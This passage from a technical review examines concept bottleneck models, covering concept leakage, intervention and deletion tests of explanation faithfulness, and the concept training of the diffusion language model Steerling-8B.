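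In independent training, the decision layer is trained only on true concept values of 0 and 1, so it does not learn to use the extra information that the predicted probabilities still contain. Combining independent training with a hard bottleneck gives the strongest protection against leakage, and Parisini and colleagues measured CTL and ICL close to zero for such models.

The loss in accuracy depends on how much the concepts leave out. In experiments by Galliamov and colleagues, the combination with all 112 bird concepts had species accuracy about 6 points lower than a joint soft model. The loss can be much larger with fewer concepts.

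### A defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary. Experts can rarely list and label every concept that matters to a decision. If the list is incomplete, the input contains relevant information that the concepts lack (I(Y;X|C) > 0), and a model with no leakage cannot use that information. In practice, the choice is then between a model that leaks and one too inaccurate to use.

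The proposal is to control where the extra information goes. On this view, leakage is "benign" if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency requires the extra part of the representation to hold whatever relevant information the concepts lack. Localisation requires the information about each named concept to stay in the part that a person changes when correcting that concept. To encourage both, the training objective also includes the decision loss computed after replacing every concept score with its true value.

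The main example uses only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. The decision layer also receives input from 500 unnamed units, which form a residual, a part of the prediction that bypasses the concepts. The model identified 73.3% of birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck with the same 22 concepts. Concept AUC was almost the same, at 0.937 and 0.939, and correcting concepts improved the decisions. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five units with the largest weights for each species. Two independently trained bottlenecks with different random seeds shared 4.5, so the residual had little effect on which concepts matter most. Without the extra loss term, the overlap was 2.0.

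This is a good reason not to give up 26 points of accuracy to avoid leakage, but a weaker reason to think the explanations remain good. Espinosa Zarlenga reasons that when the list of concepts is incomplete, the concepts cannot fully explain even a leak-free model's predictions. But the concepts in such a model fully determine its decision, even when that decision is wrong. They just cannot explain the right answer. An analyst who wants to know why the model rejected a payment needs an explanation of the model's decision.

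Comparing only the largest weights also misses the combined effect of the small ones, since hundreds of small weights can add up to more than five large ones. If the concepts raised the log-odds of fraud by 0.5 and the residual raised them by 3, a list of concepts would omit most of the reason for the alert, even if every concept was correct and had a sensible weight.

Improvement under correction is not decisive either, because a model can respond well to corrections even when its units match their names rather loosely. In another experiment in the same paper, a network trained with the extra loss but no concept loss also improved when people "corrected" the units assigned to concepts, although those units predicted their concepts with an AUC of only 0.81.

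*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote four months later, proves that the two conditions do not make corrections safe. In a numerical version of the proof, the target is Y = C + 10U, where C is a named concept and U is a missing factor. The residual records only whether the predicted concept differs from U, and the decision layer computes U from the residual and the concept value. Suppose C and U are both 1, so Y = 11, but the model predicts C = 0. The residual is "different", so the decision layer correctly computes U = 1 and outputs 10, which is off by 1. If a person then corrects C to 1, the residual is still "different", so the decision layer computes U = 0 and outputs 1, which is off by 10.

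The same paper tested partial corrections on birds, using 80 different sets of 50 concepts. With the loss that Espinosa Zarlenga proposed, correcting all 50 concepts helped slightly on average. But 91.2% of the sampled orders of correction at some point raised the average loss above its level with no corrections. Adding a penalty for harmful steps reduced this share to 51.4% and made the worst increases very small, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. Harm was more common when the concepts left out more of the relevant information.

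Parisini and colleagues are stricter than Espinosa Zarlenga. They regard a task as unsuitable for a concept-based approach if even a flexible classifier cannot make good decisions from the true concepts and no further concept labels are available. A reasonable compromise is to allow a residual but keep it separate from the named scores, and to show the user how much it contributed to each decision. The defence of extra information is much less convincing when that information is encoded in the decimals of the "suspicious payment" score, where the user cannot notice it.

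### Do weak labels make leakage worse?

There are reasons to expect concept scores learned from weak labels to carry information beyond their names, which is called leakage. A rule system that covers only some concepts leaves the concept list incomplete, which increases leakage. Random label errors pull scores towards 0.5, where the decision loss can move them most easily. When labels are poor, people may also reduce the weight on the concept loss.

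No study seems to have isolated the effect of weak labels on leakage. Debole and colleagues come closest, with mixed results. On photographs of faces, some models with machine-made labels leaked far more than the model with human labels, but LaBo, which also uses machine-made labels, leaked about as much as the human-labeled one. On birds, the model with human labels was among those that leaked most. On drawn shapes, the two models that use CLIP's similarities leaked, while the one trained on a detector's labels leaked little. These models also differ in architecture and training, so the differences in leakage may not come from the labels. A clean experiment would train the same network on the same images, once with expert labels and once with weak ones, and measure both for leakage against the expert labels.

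The choice of reference labels matters because a weak label can contain information about the decision beyond the concept it names. Suppose a fraud team wrote the rule for "suspicious delivery" to catch a particular kind of fraud. The rule's labels may then predict fraud better than an expert's judgement of the delivery would. If a network copies the rule perfectly, its scores show no leakage relative to the rule's labels, because they contain nothing those labels lack, but they do show leakage relative to the expert's labels.

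## How is faithfulness tested, and what do the tests find?

Leakage measures compare concept scores with true labels, so they show what the scores contain but not how the model uses them. To test that, researchers change, for example, a concept score or part of the image and record how the output changes.

### Correcting a concept

The most direct test is to intervene by correcting one of the model's concept predictions. If the decision changes, the model can respond to that concept. If decisions also become more accurate, the model probably uses the concept in roughly the way its name suggests. But the result depends on how the model handles corrections.

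Concepts tend to occur together. In bird photographs, a black crown usually comes with a black throat, so someone who learns that the crown is black should also expect a black throat. But when someone corrects one concept's score, an ordinary bottleneck leaves the other scores unchanged, so the decision layer may receive a combination of concepts that hardly ever occurs.

Park's latent class concept bottleneck model, published in November 2026, passes corrections on to related concepts. It assumes that each image belongs to one of several hidden types, or latent classes, each with its own typical combination of concepts, and that the concepts are independent within a class. In Park's example, people with earrings often wear a necklace too, because both are common among people who have dressed up. But among dressed-up people, wearing earrings doesn't make a necklace more likely.

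For each image, the model predicts a weight πₖ for each class k and the probability pₖⱼ that concept j is present in that class. When a person confirms that concept j is present, Bayes' rule gives the new weights:

πₖ′ = πₖ·pₖⱼ / Σₗ πₗ·pₗⱼ.

If the concept is absent, 1 − p replaces p. The probability of any other concept i becomes Σₖ πₖ′·pₖᵢ.

Suppose there are two classes of birds, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. A black crown and a black throat each have a probability of 0.9 in the first class and 0.1 in the second. The overall probability of a black throat is then 0.34. After a person confirms that the crown is black, the weight of the first class rises to 0.79 and the probability of a black throat rises to 0.74.

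Park compared this model with an ordinary hard bottleneck and with a stochastic concept bottleneck model, which links concepts through correlated logits. Simulated users corrected the most uncertain concepts first. After five corrections, the share of birds identified correctly rose from 72.4% to 96.9% for the latent class model, from 69.9% to 87.5% for the stochastic model, and from 67.3% to 76.8% for the hard bottleneck.

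The bird data probably exaggerate the advantage, because all photographs of a species share the same concept labels, so a few correct labels can nearly identify the species. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the average accuracy during correction was 51.0%, 48.5% and 45.2%. Rapid improvement also shows that the model predicts well from corrected concepts, but not necessarily that its explanation was faithful before the corrections.

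### Corrections with few labels

In another experiment, Park trained with only 30%, 10% or 3% of the concept labels. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-100 before and after 50 corrections in random order.

| Labels kept | Latent class model | Hard bottleneck | Label-free model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 65.5 → 67.5 | 62.0 → 64.0 | 64.8 → 61.2 |
| 30% | 64.2 → 66.6 | 62.6 → 64.4 | 63.9 → 60.6 |
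| 10% | 60.9 → 62.6 | 60.3 → 61.6 | 63.4 → 60.8 |
| 3% | 59.2 → 60.1 | 57.6 → 58.1 | 62.3 → 59.5 |

With 10% or 3% of the labels, the label-free model made the best decisions until someone corrected it. Corrections lowered its accuracy in every row, which suggests that it relied on something other than the named concepts.

The latent class model did not always benefit from corrections either. On CIFAR-10 with 3% of the labels, 50 corrections lowered its accuracy from 87.9% to 87.5%, while the hard bottleneck improved from 87.4% to 88.5%. The latent class model may have learned unreliable links between concepts from so few labels. In a separate experiment on birds with human labels, it did better than the stochastic model with half of the labels missing (70.8% against 69.1%) but worse with 70% missing (65.6% against 67.3%).

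Another weakness of the CIFAR results is that CLIP produced the concept labels for both the training and the test images. A "correction" therefore replaced the model's concept prediction with CLIP's label. The experiment shows how well the models respond to CLIP's labels, which may not match what a person would see in the photograph.

### Tests with a known answer

On real data, nobody knows exactly which concepts determine the right decision. *Measuring What Matters* avoids this problem by using drawings of robots that belong to one of two invented types, Glorps and Drents. A robot's type depends on its point score. Five features, such as a round head, add 6 points each, and pointy feet add 8. Knees subtract 3 points and elbows subtract 2. A robot with more than 16.5 points is almost always a Glorp.

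An ordinary network without concepts classified 88% of the robots correctly. A bottleneck with the right list of concepts classified 84.5% correctly, partly because the drawings were too small for it to detect knees. With perfect corrections, the bottleneck reached 92.0%.

The researchers then replaced "pointy feet" with six specific foot shapes, as annotators might if they had seen only some of the robots. In the test, 40% of the robots had a foot shape that was not on the list. Corrections cannot supply a missing concept, so even with every listed concept corrected, the model was right about only 77% of these robots, compared with 92% of the others.

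When CLIP labelled the concepts, correcting them reduced accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. This may be because the decision layer learned the wrong meaning for each concept from CLIP's labels, or because it relied on the exact scores, which any correction overwrites.

To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers "corrected" each concept to the model's own yes-or-no answer. This changes no answers, so a model that uses only the answers should make the same decisions. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots selected for correction. The label-free method trained the bottleneck on the two machine-made lists.

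| Model and concepts | Model's own answers | True answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, correct list | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Concept embedding model, correct list | −16.4 | +18.0 |
| Bottleneck, labelled by CLIP | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Bottleneck, list written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |

For the machine-made lists, most or all of the harm came from overwriting the scores. The researchers conclude that these models rely on leakage. But some of the harm may have another cause. A correction sets a label-free score to the 5th or 95th percentile of its training scores, and the decision layer's training data may seldom have contained several such extreme values together.

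This check needs decision labels but no expert concept labels, so it would suit a company that knows which payments were fraudulent but has few notes from analysts. However, a hard bottleneck passes automatically, even if its yes-or-no answers are wrong.

Corrections had similar effects on real images. On photographs of skin lesions, correcting concepts that clinicians had labelled raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%. In a label-free model, correcting two concepts lowered accuracy from 69.7% to 60.0%, and correcting all seven brought it back only to 68.8%. On 25 bird species, correcting every concept raised accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6% with human labels but lowered it from 84.8% to 44.5% in the label-free model. The bird results come from a single run.

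### A good leakage score without a bottleneck

The same benchmark shows why one metric is not enough. It includes an energy-based concept bottleneck model, which trains concept detection and decision-making together. On the incomplete list of concepts, this model's concepts-task leakage was 0.002, compared with 0.052 for the ordinary bottleneck and 0.108 for the worst model. The energy-based model's interconcept leakage was zero. These figures also come from a single run.

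By these measures it was the most trustworthy of the four models. But until someone corrects a concept, it predicts the robot's type from the image without using the concept scores, so extra information in those scores would do little to improve the prediction. An explanation that listed the detected concepts would have low leakage but would not describe how the model reached its decision.

An intervention test could also mislead a user here, because the model switches to predicting from the concepts after the first correction. If the decision then changes, the user could easily conclude that the original concept score had mattered. When the model's own answers were supplied, accuracy on the selected robots fell by 6.0 points although no concept had changed, which reveals the switch. A leakage score is therefore worth reporting only alongside evidence that the decision depends on the concepts.

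### Removing a concept and retraining

Deleting a concept from a trained model tests whether the model uses it. If the model is then retrained, the test instead measures whether a new model can perform the task without that concept.

The robot researchers did something similar by refitting the decision layer with a rule that knees must not count against a robot being a Glorp. A practitioner might add such a rule, since robots of both types have knees. But knees do count against it in the true formula, so the best weight the rule allowed was zero, and knees dropped out of the decision. Accuracy on the training data fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%. On new robots, accuracy before corrections rose, because the model no longer relied on a knee detector that did no better than chance.

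Yet knees were the concept that most often needed correcting. Without them, full correction raised accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 points for the unrestricted model. Accuracy may therefore stay high after a concept is removed only because the model could not detect it, even if the concept is important. An unwanted concept may also still influence the model after it is removed from the list, because other concept scores may encode the same information.

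### Looking in the right place

A concept score should depend on the part of the image that contains the concept. In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in two ways. They first used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions that most influence a score, and checked whether the highlighted area included the right body part. They then blacked out that part and measured how much of the concept score remained.

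Their own model, LCBM, learns a typical image feature for each concept and penalises concept scores that depend on other regions. The table compares it with two earlier models that need no human concept labels. All figures are percentages.

| Images | Right part highlighted: label-free | VLG-CBM | LCBM | Score left after blackout: label-free | VLG-CBM | LCBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 65 | 54 | 72 | 87 | 90 | 79 |
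| Animals | 57 | 55 | 82 | 94 | 99 | 88 |
| Skin disease | 87 | 65 | 85 | 81 | 89 | 66 |

On photographs of animals, VLG-CBM's concept scores hardly changed when the relevant body part was no longer visible. Although its labels come from a detector that draws a box around each concept, a network trained on those labels can learn to predict them from anything else in the picture. For example, it may recognise the animal from its head and infer the colour of its tail.

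The percentages for the blackout test make the models look somewhat less sensitive than they are, because Jeon and colleagues convert each raw score with a sigmoid, which turns a neutral score of zero into 0.5. The bird figures imply an average converted score of about 0.86 before the blackout, so a concept that fell to neutral would still keep 58% of its score. LCBM keeps 79%, which is a modest drop even by that standard.

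A concept score can fail this test and still be correct, since the hidden tail may really be striped. But the score would then be a poor explanation of what the model detected in the image, and it would probably be wrong for an unusual animal. Passing the test doesn't prove that a score measures the named concept, because a score for "black beak" may depend entirely on the beak but respond to its shape instead of its colour.

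Jeon and colleagues also used GPT-4o to check whether the concepts that contributed most to each decision were visible in the photograph. On birds, GPT-4o judged 68% of them visible for VLG-CBM and 45% for the label-free model. VLG-CBM was therefore better at naming concepts that were present, even though it was worse at locating concepts in the image.

### Deleting and restoring concepts

Deletion and insertion tests check whether an explanation ranks concepts in the right order of importance. A deletion test removes concepts one at a time, starting with the one ranked most important, and measures accuracy after each removal. If the ranking is right, accuracy should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from a blank representation and restores the concepts in the same order, in which case accuracy should recover quickly.

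Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, used both tests on post-hoc explanations of image networks. FACE collects the network's internal activations A for many images of one class and approximates them as

A ≈ UWᵀ,

where W describes 25 concepts and U records how strongly each image shows them. None of the numbers in U and W can be negative, so concepts only add up and never cancel out.

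Two earlier methods, ICE and CRAFT, look for the closest approximation to the activations. A close approximation can still lead the network to a different answer. For images of trains that the network had classified correctly, only 40% kept the right class after CRAFT's reconstruction. FACE therefore minimises

½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ·KL(h(A) ‖ h(UWᵀ)),

where h is the rest of the network. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises differences between the network's predictions from the original activations and from the reconstructed ones.

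The table gives results for ResNet-34, a standard image network. The deletion score is the area above the accuracy curve. Higher scores are better on both tests.

| Images | Deletion: ICE | CRAFT | FACE | Insertion: ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Everyday scenes (COCO) | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

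FACE does best throughout, but its scores on faces are much lower for deletion than for insertion. Bhusal and colleagues attribute this to the task having only four classes. With every concept deleted, the network still gives some answer, which would be right about a quarter of the time if the classes were equally common. In that case, the deletion score could not rise much above 0.75 however good the ranking, so scores from tasks with different numbers of classes are not comparable.

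The second term in FACE's loss also guarantees that the absolute differences between the original and reconstructed class probabilities add up to at most √(2·KL). On ImageNet, the average KL divergence was 0.22, which gives a limit of 0.66, where the largest possible total is 2. This limit is fairly loose, and CRAFT's divergence was not much worse at 0.24, so the guarantee can explain little of FACE's advantage in the deletion test.

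A more basic problem with deletion tests is that removing concepts from the activations can produce a combination that no real image would cause. The network may then fail because the input is unfamiliar rather than because it has lost information it needs. Deletion tests also underestimate the importance of concepts that duplicate each other, since deleting one leaves the other in place.

In one example, CRAFT explained the class "gray hair" by the hair, ICE by the forehead, and FACE by facial features. Bhusal and colleagues take FACE's explanation as evidence of what the network uses. They may well be right, since age shows in the face, but no independent check confirms it. They also did not test whether people understand FACE's concepts.

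### Explanations built into the network

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) builds the concepts into an image network instead of fitting them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder in the middle of the network represents the activations with a few concepts out of 8,192 or more. The later layers receive only the activations reconstructed from those concepts, so every decision must be computed from them.

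The later layers are B-cos layers. For a given image, each one multiplies its input by a set of weights and adds no constant. These successive multiplications are equivalent to a single one, so the score for a class is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions. In one photograph of a school bus, the concept "yellow" supplied 4.3% of the score. On ImageNet, FaCT's accuracy was less than three percentage points below that of the same network without the autoencoder.

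Even when concept contributions add up exactly to the score, a concept's contribution can differ from its causal effect. The weights in a B-cos layer depend on the input, so deleting one concept also changes the weights on the others. If "yellow" contributed two points, the score might fall by one or three without it. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore also ran a deletion test. Removing concepts in order of their contributions lowered scores and accuracy faster than removing them in the order given by importance measures from earlier post-hoc methods.

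At one layer, deleting a few concepts caused accuracy to collapse. The researchers traced this to a small group of concepts that contribute to every decision. These concepts affect accuracy but do little to explain why the network chose "school bus" over "taxi". FaCT's ranking still did best when the test left these concepts in place.

This comparison favours built-in explanations only for measuring importance, because every ranking applied to the same concepts in the same network. It does not show that FaCT's concepts are better than FACE's, and neither study tested the other's method. FACE's practical advantage is that it can explain an existing convolutional network, whereas FaCT needs a network with B-cos layers. In its current form, FACE cannot explain a vision transformer.

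Neither method ensures that concepts are named accurately. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues examined a basketball photograph that the network had classified as volleyball. One concept that supported both answers seemed to them to respond to limbs, but an automatic naming tool labeled it "flexible". The tool labeled another concept "rugby", which they described as a person with a shirt. The contributions of these concepts are exact regardless of their names, but a user who read "rugby" in the explanation would misunderstand the concept.

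The FaCT study also asked 38 volunteers to rate, from 1 to 5, how easily they could find a meaning in 200 of its concepts and 60 ordinary channels of a B-cos network. For each one, they saw the ten images that activated it most. They rated FaCT's concepts far higher than the channels. Different groups saw the same concepts with and without the responsible pixels highlighted. Highlighting raised the scores of concepts from early layers by about 0.5 points on average.

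Some of that increase may be an artefact of selection, because the published comparison covers concepts that scored 2.5 or less without highlighting, and concepts chosen for low scores tend to score higher when other people rate them. The ratings also measure whether a concept seems meaningful, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The volunteers did not have to predict a decision or correct a concept.

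### Why tests disagree

*ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) audits concept predictions by altering regions of an image and recording how much each concept score changes. It then trains a simple model, called a surrogate, to predict those changes, giving more weight to images that remain close to the original. The audit checks whether the right regions matter, how well the surrogate fits, and whether the results are faithful, stable and consistent.

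They applied it to photographs of the retina, where the concepts include lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc. MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images, matched concepts to the right regions better than a vision-language model did. The vision-language model gave more faithful results for blood vessels and was more stable under some kinds of image defect. Reliability varied from concept to concept, so an average over all concepts could hide an unreliable one.

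The surrogate explained about 85% of the variation in MedSAM's responses. The responses were therefore predictable, but they could still be wrong. A model that always mistook a smudge on the lens for a lesion could be just as predictable. The audit also examines only how the image affects the concepts, not how the concepts affect a diagnosis.

Tests sometimes disagree without any error. Suppose a fraud score rises by 3 points if a payment has a suspicious email or device, and by another 2 if both the device and the payment method are suspicious. A payment with all three scores 5. In an insertion test, the email alone adds 3 points and the payment method alone adds none, so the email ranks higher. In a deletion test, removing the email changes nothing because the device still adds the 3 points, but removing the payment method lowers the score to 3, so the payment method ranks higher.

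Both rankings are correct, but they serve different purposes. An analyst who wants to know what was enough to raise the alarm needs the insertion result, and a customer who wants to know what to change needs the deletion result. This is one way that different measures can rank two explanations in opposite orders, as Shanklin and colleagues found in their November 2026 analysis of faithfulness criteria. Anyone who claims that an explanation is faithful therefore needs to specify which changes the explanation is supposed to predict.

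### Who makes the corrections

Park's correction experiments and those in the robot benchmark used stored labels or simulated users. Real users make mistakes, and how much their corrections help depends on which concepts they get wrong. *Measuring What Matters* compared corrections from a simulated expert with corrections from a small language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Both were right about 80% of the time, but the expert's corrections gave the ordinary bottleneck 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have given, while the language model's gave 11%.

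The expert's errors were spread evenly across concepts, but the language model's answers about knees, the concept that most often needed correcting, were guesses. When the researchers swapped only the two sets of answers about knees, the results swapped too. A newer model would probably recognise knees, but the same problem could arise with any concept that is hard for both the detector and the person correcting it to identify.

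In a study by Bogani and colleagues, real users benefited from a concept model only when they could easily identify the concepts. Fraud concepts may often be hard to identify, since it is harder to judge whether a delivery is suspicious than whether a robot has knees.

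## Does the approach work for a general language model?

Feedzai's fraud models made one yes-or-no decision per payment from at most 14 concepts. A general language model chooses among about 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at every position, on any subject. It needs a far longer list of concepts, and experts could never label enough text with them.

The main attempt so far is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that learned from machine-made labels for 33,732 concepts. Guide Labs announced the release of its weights in February (*Steerling-8B*, 2026), and Madsen and colleagues described its training in June.

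Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. During training, it learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens in a text. To write, it starts with a block of 64 hidden tokens and fills them in step by step. Its decision task is to predict each hidden token, and its concept task is to recognise a passage's topic and features such as its tone.

### How Atlas made the labels

Madsen and colleagues found no existing list of concepts that was broad enough, so they built a system called Atlas to make one. It works in three stages:

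1. **Tagging.** The researchers sampled 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers and code, and split them into 44 million passages. Most passages have about 150 tokens. Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Instruct, an openly available language model, wrote 10 to 15 short tags for each. A passage about finding rare Pokémon, for example, got the tags "gaming" and "informational-guide". This produced about 500 million tags, of which 14 million were distinct.
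2. **Grouping.** A program turned each distinct tag into a vector and sorted the vectors into 80,000 clusters, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" should end up together. Mistral rated how coherent each cluster was, and the program discarded about 17,000. Mistral then named the others, and the program merged near-duplicates in several rounds. About 33,600 concepts remained. The researchers added about 126 labels from fixed lists, mostly for tone.
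3. **Labelling.** A smaller model learned to assign these concepts from 2.3 million of the tagged passages. It then labelled about 11 billion passages, or 1.5 trillion tokens.

The list of concepts reflects the training text rather than anyone's judgement of what an explanation needs. About 38% of the concepts belong to science and 8% to medicine. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that most of the concepts describe the topic of a passage. A topic can explain why "goalkeeper" is a likely word in a match report, but not why "were" follows "they".

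### How good are the labels?

Mistral also judged label quality by rating how strongly each label applied to its passage, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central). The original tags averaged 3.62, the concepts derived from them 3.50, and the smaller model's labels on new passages 2.94.

A rating of 2 counted as a success, although the judge's instructions define it as a weak or tangential connection. By this lenient standard, 95.5% of passages had an acceptable average. The 2.94 figure is more informative. It is just below "moderately present", so many of the labels that trained Steerling-8B must fit only loosely.

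People who rated samples of 50 passages in the first two stages gave scores about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's, so Mistral was not obviously too generous a judge. But Mistral rated only labels that the smaller model had assigned, so its ratings don't cover the concepts that the smaller model missed.

Since a language model named the concepts, a fluent name could also hide a meaningless cluster. Madsen and colleagues tested this by showing people the words most typical of each concept, as measured by

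lift = P(w|c) / P(w),

where P(w|c) is how often word w occurs in passages labelled with concept c, and P(w) is how often it occurs overall. A word that is 20 times as common in those passages as in the whole collection has a lift of 20.

In the first phase, nine people saw word lists for 100 concepts without the concepts' names. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses, a borderline one in 27% and no coherent concept in 17%. In the second phase, eight people rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 concepts. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other participants and 2.72 or less for names taken from similar but wrong concepts.

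Atlas therefore names its concepts at least as well as people working from a list of words, though Mistral had the advantage of access to 50 to 100 of the underlying tags. The second phase covered only 0.1% of the concepts. It also compared the names with the labelled text, so it cannot show whether the scores inside Steerling-8B match them.

### From passage labels to token scores

Atlas labels whole passages, but Steerling-8B computes a score k for each concept at each token. To compare the two, training combines the token scores into a probability that the concept appears somewhere in the passage:

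P = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − kₙ).

If three tokens score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, then P = 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The concept loss is the cross-entropy between P and the passage's label.

By the chain rule, if the passage has the label, training raises each token's logit in proportion to k(1 − P)/P, which here is 0.06, 0.11 and 0.28. The highest-scoring token's logit is raised the most, so an early guess about which word expresses the concept tends to reinforce itself. One high score is enough to satisfy the label, even if it is on the wrong word.

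The formula is also sensitive to passage length. If 150 tokens each score 0.01, P is 0.78, so unrelated words must score very close to zero. The loss uses only the hidden tokens, so if the one word that expresses a concept is visible, the label will push up the scores of other words instead.

### Treating unlabelled concepts as absent

Atlas records only that a concept is present, never that it is absent. The researchers therefore treated unassigned concepts as unknown when they trained the smaller labelling model. But the concept loss for Steerling-8B treats every unlabelled concept as absent. In the example with three tokens, a missing label would lower their logits in proportion to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, exactly as an "absent" label on each token would.

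These omissions are unlikely to be random. If they were, they would lower the scores but leave the ranking of passages correct, as with a fraud rule that misses cases at random. But the labelling model can assign only a limited number of concepts to each passage, so passages with many concepts are more likely to have some left out. Atlas also has overlapping concepts, and a passage labelled with one of them may count as a negative example for another.

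The published concept loss is hard to interpret because the labels are rare. On new passages, the labelling model assigned roughly eight of the 33,732 concepts to each. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8/33,732, would have an average loss of about 0.002, the same figure that Madsen and colleagues report for Steerling-8B.

Guide Labs offers better evidence, reporting an AUC of 96.2% for recognising the named concepts. This still allows many false alarms. On average, 3.8% of the passages without a given label score higher than a passage with it. In a set of 10,000 passages, that is about 380, while only two or three would carry the label of a typical concept. Some of those 380 may contain the concept, but incomplete labels make this impossible to check.

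### Splitting each prediction into parts

At each position, Steerling-8B's main network produces a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers from which the final layer predicts the token. The concept module splits it into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε.

The first part, k̂, is the sum of the named concepts' learned vectors, each multiplied by its concept's score. The second part, û, is the same kind of sum over 101,196 unlabeled concepts that the model learns on its own. The residual ε is whatever remains.

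The final layer gives each possible token y a logit by multiplying h by that token's vector W. The logit therefore splits in the same way:

logit = k̂·W + û·W + ε·W.

For the token "goal", the named concepts might contribute 2 points, the unnamed ones 1.5 and the residual 0.5, for a total of 4. The 2 points from the named concepts can be split by concept, with "football", for example, contributing 1.2.

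The split is exact for any set of concepts, however bad. Madsen and colleagues point out that the parts always add up to the original h, because the residual is defined as the difference. If the named concepts contributed 3 points to "goal" instead of 2, the residual would contribute 1 less and the prediction would stay the same. This could not happen in a strict bottleneck, which has no residual.

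An intervention on Steerling-8B therefore has to hold the residual fixed. Deleting "football" then lowers the logit for "goal" by exactly 1.2 points. To stop the model from relying on the residual, training randomly deletes some of it, at a rate that rises from 10% to 30%.

### The losses and the leakage schedule

Training minimises the sum of four losses, all with equal weight:

L = L_language + L_concept + L_reconstruction + L_independence.

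The first measures how well the model predicts hidden tokens, and the second is the concept loss. The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to represent what is left of h after subtracting the labelled concepts. The independence loss penalises linear correlation between the named and unnamed parts, so that they don't represent the same information.

When labels are missing, the reconstruction loss can push information about named concepts into unnamed ones. For example, if a passage is about football but lacks the football label, the football information stays in the remainder that the unnamed concepts must reproduce. The independence loss works against this, but only for linear relationships.

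None of these losses directly penalises leakage. Madsen and colleagues try to limit it by scheduling how often the concept labels replace the predicted concept scores when the model forms its prediction. The replacement happens with probability α, and when it does, the language loss cannot change the scores. The value of α starts at 1, as in independent training of a bottleneck, falls to 0.5 during pretraining on 1.2 trillion tokens, and reaches 0 during further training on 150 billion.

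A trial with a smaller model suggests that the schedule for α matters. The researchers had Mistral rate alignment, which is how well the tokens that a concept promotes match its name, from 1 to 5. Alignment reached about 3.7 when α stayed at 0.5, but only about 2.6 when α fell to 0 during pretraining. Language performance was the same either way, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the drop in alignment.

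In the full-size model, α reached 0 only at the end, and alignment rose slightly from 3.73 to 3.77. Early training on the labels may have fixed the concepts' meanings well enough to last. But alignment concerns only the words a concept promotes, and Madsen and colleagues do not report a direct measure of leakage.

### Five conditions for interpretability

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training meets five conditions. The table compares each condition with the evidence about Steerling-8B's concepts.

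| Condition | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The concept variable takes part in computing the output | Holds by design, since each concept is a term in the sum |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts how much the output changes when the variable changes | Follows from the arithmetic if the residual stays fixed; no reported comparison of predicted and observed changes |
| Validity | Training prepared the model for the kind of change used in the test | Short training phases with injected concepts |
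| Interpretation | The description says accurately what the variable encodes | Human study of names; alignment of 3.77 out of 5 |
| Coverage | The concepts account for a large enough share of the prediction, and the rest is reported | Contribution of 0.876, including unnamed concepts |

The first three conditions make up causal faithfulness, and the last two make up semantic faithfulness. The evidence is weaker for semantic faithfulness, because an alignment of 3.77 means that a typical concept promotes mostly relevant tokens and some unrelated ones. The alignment score also gives little evidence about which texts raise the concept's score.

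The steering experiments come closest to an intervention test. To steer the model towards a concept, the researchers added the concept's vector to the hidden states in several layers of the main network. They followed the procedure of *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering language models, and used 72 random concepts. Mistral gave the resulting text two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how clearly it expressed the concept and one for how well it read. The table also gives the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either is low.

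| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after pretraining | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt, after pretraining | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After pretraining, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly they were injected. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the validity condition, because pretraining had not included injected concepts. They added short training phases that reward the model for activating an injected concept and for producing words with a high lift for it. In a trial, the harmonic mean was 1.09 without these phases and 1.19 with them.

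Steering clearly changes what the model writes about, so the concept vectors have some of the intended effect, but overall it did no better than describing the concept in the prompt. Steering also doesn't test agreement, because the injected vector passes through further layers before reaching the concept module, and the sum of contributions doesn't predict how those layers will change it.

### How much do the named concepts contribute?

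The contribution of 0.876 is the share of the logit that comes from concepts, calculated from absolute values:

(|k̂·W| + |û·W|) / (|k̂·W| + |û·W| + |ε·W|).

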